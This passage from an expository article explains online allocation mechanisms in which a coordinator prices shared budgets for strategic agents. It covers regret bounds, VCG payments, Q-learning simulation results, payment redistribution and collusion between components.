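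The comparison works only if agents are impatient. Dai and colleagues assume that $w$ is below 1, though the coordinator doesn't need to know its value. With $w = 0.99$ in the same example, the possible gain is above the cost unless more than 1,800 rounds remain. The epoch is shorter than that, so the bounds don't rule out a misreport of 0.1 in any round.

### The value lost to safeguards

Dai and colleagues measure regret, the total value lost compared with the best allocation in hindsight. Each epoch adds some loss from exploration and from misreports near its end, so the coordinator wants few epochs. But it also wants many, because it learns the right price slowly if it rarely updates. Ignoring constants, the two losses over $T$ rounds with $L$ epochs are about

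$$L \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{T}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

Over a million rounds, 1,000 epochs give losses of 1,000 and about 31,600 from the two sources, while 100,000 epochs give losses of 100,000 and about 3,200. The best balance is 10,000 epochs, with a loss of 10,000 from each source. This is the simpler mechanism's regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

The improved mechanism learns the price faster by using past reports. Since these are nearly truthful, the coordinator can replay earlier rounds with a new price and estimate how much the winners would have consumed. The best price and this estimate depend on each other, so the coordinator looks for a price that is consistent with the consumption it predicts at that price. This reduces the regret to about $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can guarantee a lower order, even with honest agents, if the coordinator doesn't know in advance how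 values are distributed.

The improved mechanism also uses longer epochs, which makes its incentives stronger in runs of practical length. Over a million rounds, it has 1,000 epochs of 1,000 rounds, as in the calculation above, while the simpler mechanism has 10,000 epochs of 100 rounds. With the same five agents and $w = 0.9$, the bounds for the simpler mechanism do not rule out a profitable misreport of 0.1 in any round.

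Both mechanisms always stay within budget, because the coordinator refuses any allocation that might exceed it. Dai and colleagues prove that both have an equilibrium in which agents report nearly truthfully in most rounds. They don't show that agents will find that equilibrium, and they don't rule out worse ones. The proofs assume that the coordinator can see how much of each budget an agent would consume, so an agent can lie only about its value.

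### Learning agents in simulation

Dai and colleagues tested one-round payments with agents that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run payoff of each possible report. They also tested the simpler mechanism in four other settings, again over 1,000 games of 1,000 rounds, and averaged the results over five independent trials. With 1,000 rounds, the theorem's schedule would give epochs of only ten rounds, too short for the proof to offer much protection, so the simulations are better evidence about the design than about the theorem.

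For comparison, the agents also trained under two standard price-update rules designed for honest users. Neither rule charges anything, so the agents had a reason to overstate their value, and they learned to do so. The table compares one of these rules, dual mirror descent, with the full mechanism, and gives total value as a share of the best possible in hindsight.

| Setting | Total value, no protection | Total value, full mechanism | Rank correlation of reports with true values, no protection | Rank correlation, full mechanism |
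|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent draws on five budgets | 67.8% | 85.0% | 0.058 | 0.754 |
| Agents are available at random | 58.6% | 85.5% | 0.253 | 0.808 |
| One agent uses one budget, the rest another | 80.5% | 89.3% | 0.008 | 0.341 |
| Agents with higher values consume more | 53.0% | 81.3% | −0.096 | 0.691 |
| Up to three units per round | 69.0% | 88.9% | 0.402 | 0.699 |

Without protection, reports in three of the five settings were almost unrelated to true values, and the other unprotected rule gave similar results. Manipulation also hurt the agents. In the setting with two separate budgets, the worst-affected agent under dual mirror descent got only 5.4% of the payoff it would have got if everyone had been honest. Under the full mechanism, it got 48.6% of the corresponding payoff. Both figures compare a mechanism with an honest version of itself, so they don't show whether agents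 were better off after paying.

These comparisons exaggerate how much of the problem is price steering, because the unprotected rules also allow an immediate gain from overstating. The earlier test with two separate budgets gives a better measure. In that test, payments alone produced a higher total value than the full mechanism but less truthful reports. Dai and colleagues also tested payments with frozen prices but no exploration. This version's total value (90.7%) and rank correlation (0.320) fell between those of the other two, and it eliminated nearly as much misallocation as the full mechanism.

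Dai and colleagues argue that frozen prices and exploration are needed to control strategic behaviour, and the misallocation figures partly support this. But they ran this comparison in only one setting, and they didn't test frozen prices and exploration without the payments. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much those two safeguards could help a coordinator that can't charge.

The improved mechanism raised total value by 2.4 to 4 percentage points in three of the four settings where Dai and colleagues tried it. In the setting with two budgets, it lowered total value from 89.3% to 85.6%, because a small price change there switches many allocations at once and the search for a consistent price often failed. Each price update also took 31 to 173 milliseconds instead of about one.

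### What the payment is worth to a component

A payment changes behaviour only if the component cares about it. Suppose component 1 values each unit of its VCG bill at $\beta$ units of its own cost. It then minimises

$$(1-r)^2 + \beta r^2,$$

and its best report is $1/(1+\beta)$. If internal credits mean nothing to it, $\beta$ is 0 and it takes the whole unit. If it values them at half their intended worth, it takes 2/3, which wastes 1/18, as much as the original misreport did. The VCG bill restores the honest share only when $\beta$ is exactly 1.

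The designers of a software component might write the bill into its objective. But a component that minimises its own cost plus everyone else's has the same goal as the coordinator, and designers who can build that could probably build an honest price-taker instead. Payments are more useful when someone else controls the objective and cares about money, such as a firm or a department with its own budget. Dai and colleagues leave settings without money to future work.

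The coordinator must also decide what to do with the revenue. If it returns the VCG payments to the two components in equal shares, then by direct calculation component 1 does best to imitate a component with cost $(z-\tfrac{4}{3})^2$. Component 1 then gets 2/3 of the capacity, and its net cost after the refund falls from 1/4 to 1/6. The gain of 1/12 is the same as from reporting 1/3 under ordinary pricing. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the coordinator never redistributes payments. Tanaka and colleagues note more generally that no mechanism can always be efficient, incentive compatible and budget balanced while leaving every participant willing to take part.

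A coordinator that needs revenue may not want VCG payments, because they can raise less than ordinary pricing does even under manipulation. In the example, VCG payments raise 1/2, while ordinary pricing raises 1 when the components are honest and 2/3 when component 1 manipulates the price.

The coordinator could avoid the extra runs by charging each component the others' full costs, without subtracting anything. Honesty would still be optimal, but with ten identical components, each would pay 2.25 for a share that saves it only 0.75, so all of them would leave if they could. Tanaka and colleagues also rule out leaving during a run, since a component could otherwise leave to avoid a large payment.

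Two components can collude to avoid the VCG payments in the example. Suppose idle capacity does no harm, and each component reports a cost of $(z-\tfrac12)^2$, as if it needed only half a unit. Each gets 1/2 and appears to impose no cost on the other, so neither pays anything. Each component's net cost falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The allocation is still efficient, but only because their needs are identical, and the price falls to zero as though the resource weren't scarce.

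If the components have separate owners, this agreement is fragile, because component 1 could break it by reporting honestly and get 3/4 of a unit at a net cost of 1/8. If one operator runs both components, it has no reason to break the agreement. The guarantees of Tanaka and colleagues, and those of Dai and colleagues, cover only a component that deviates alone.
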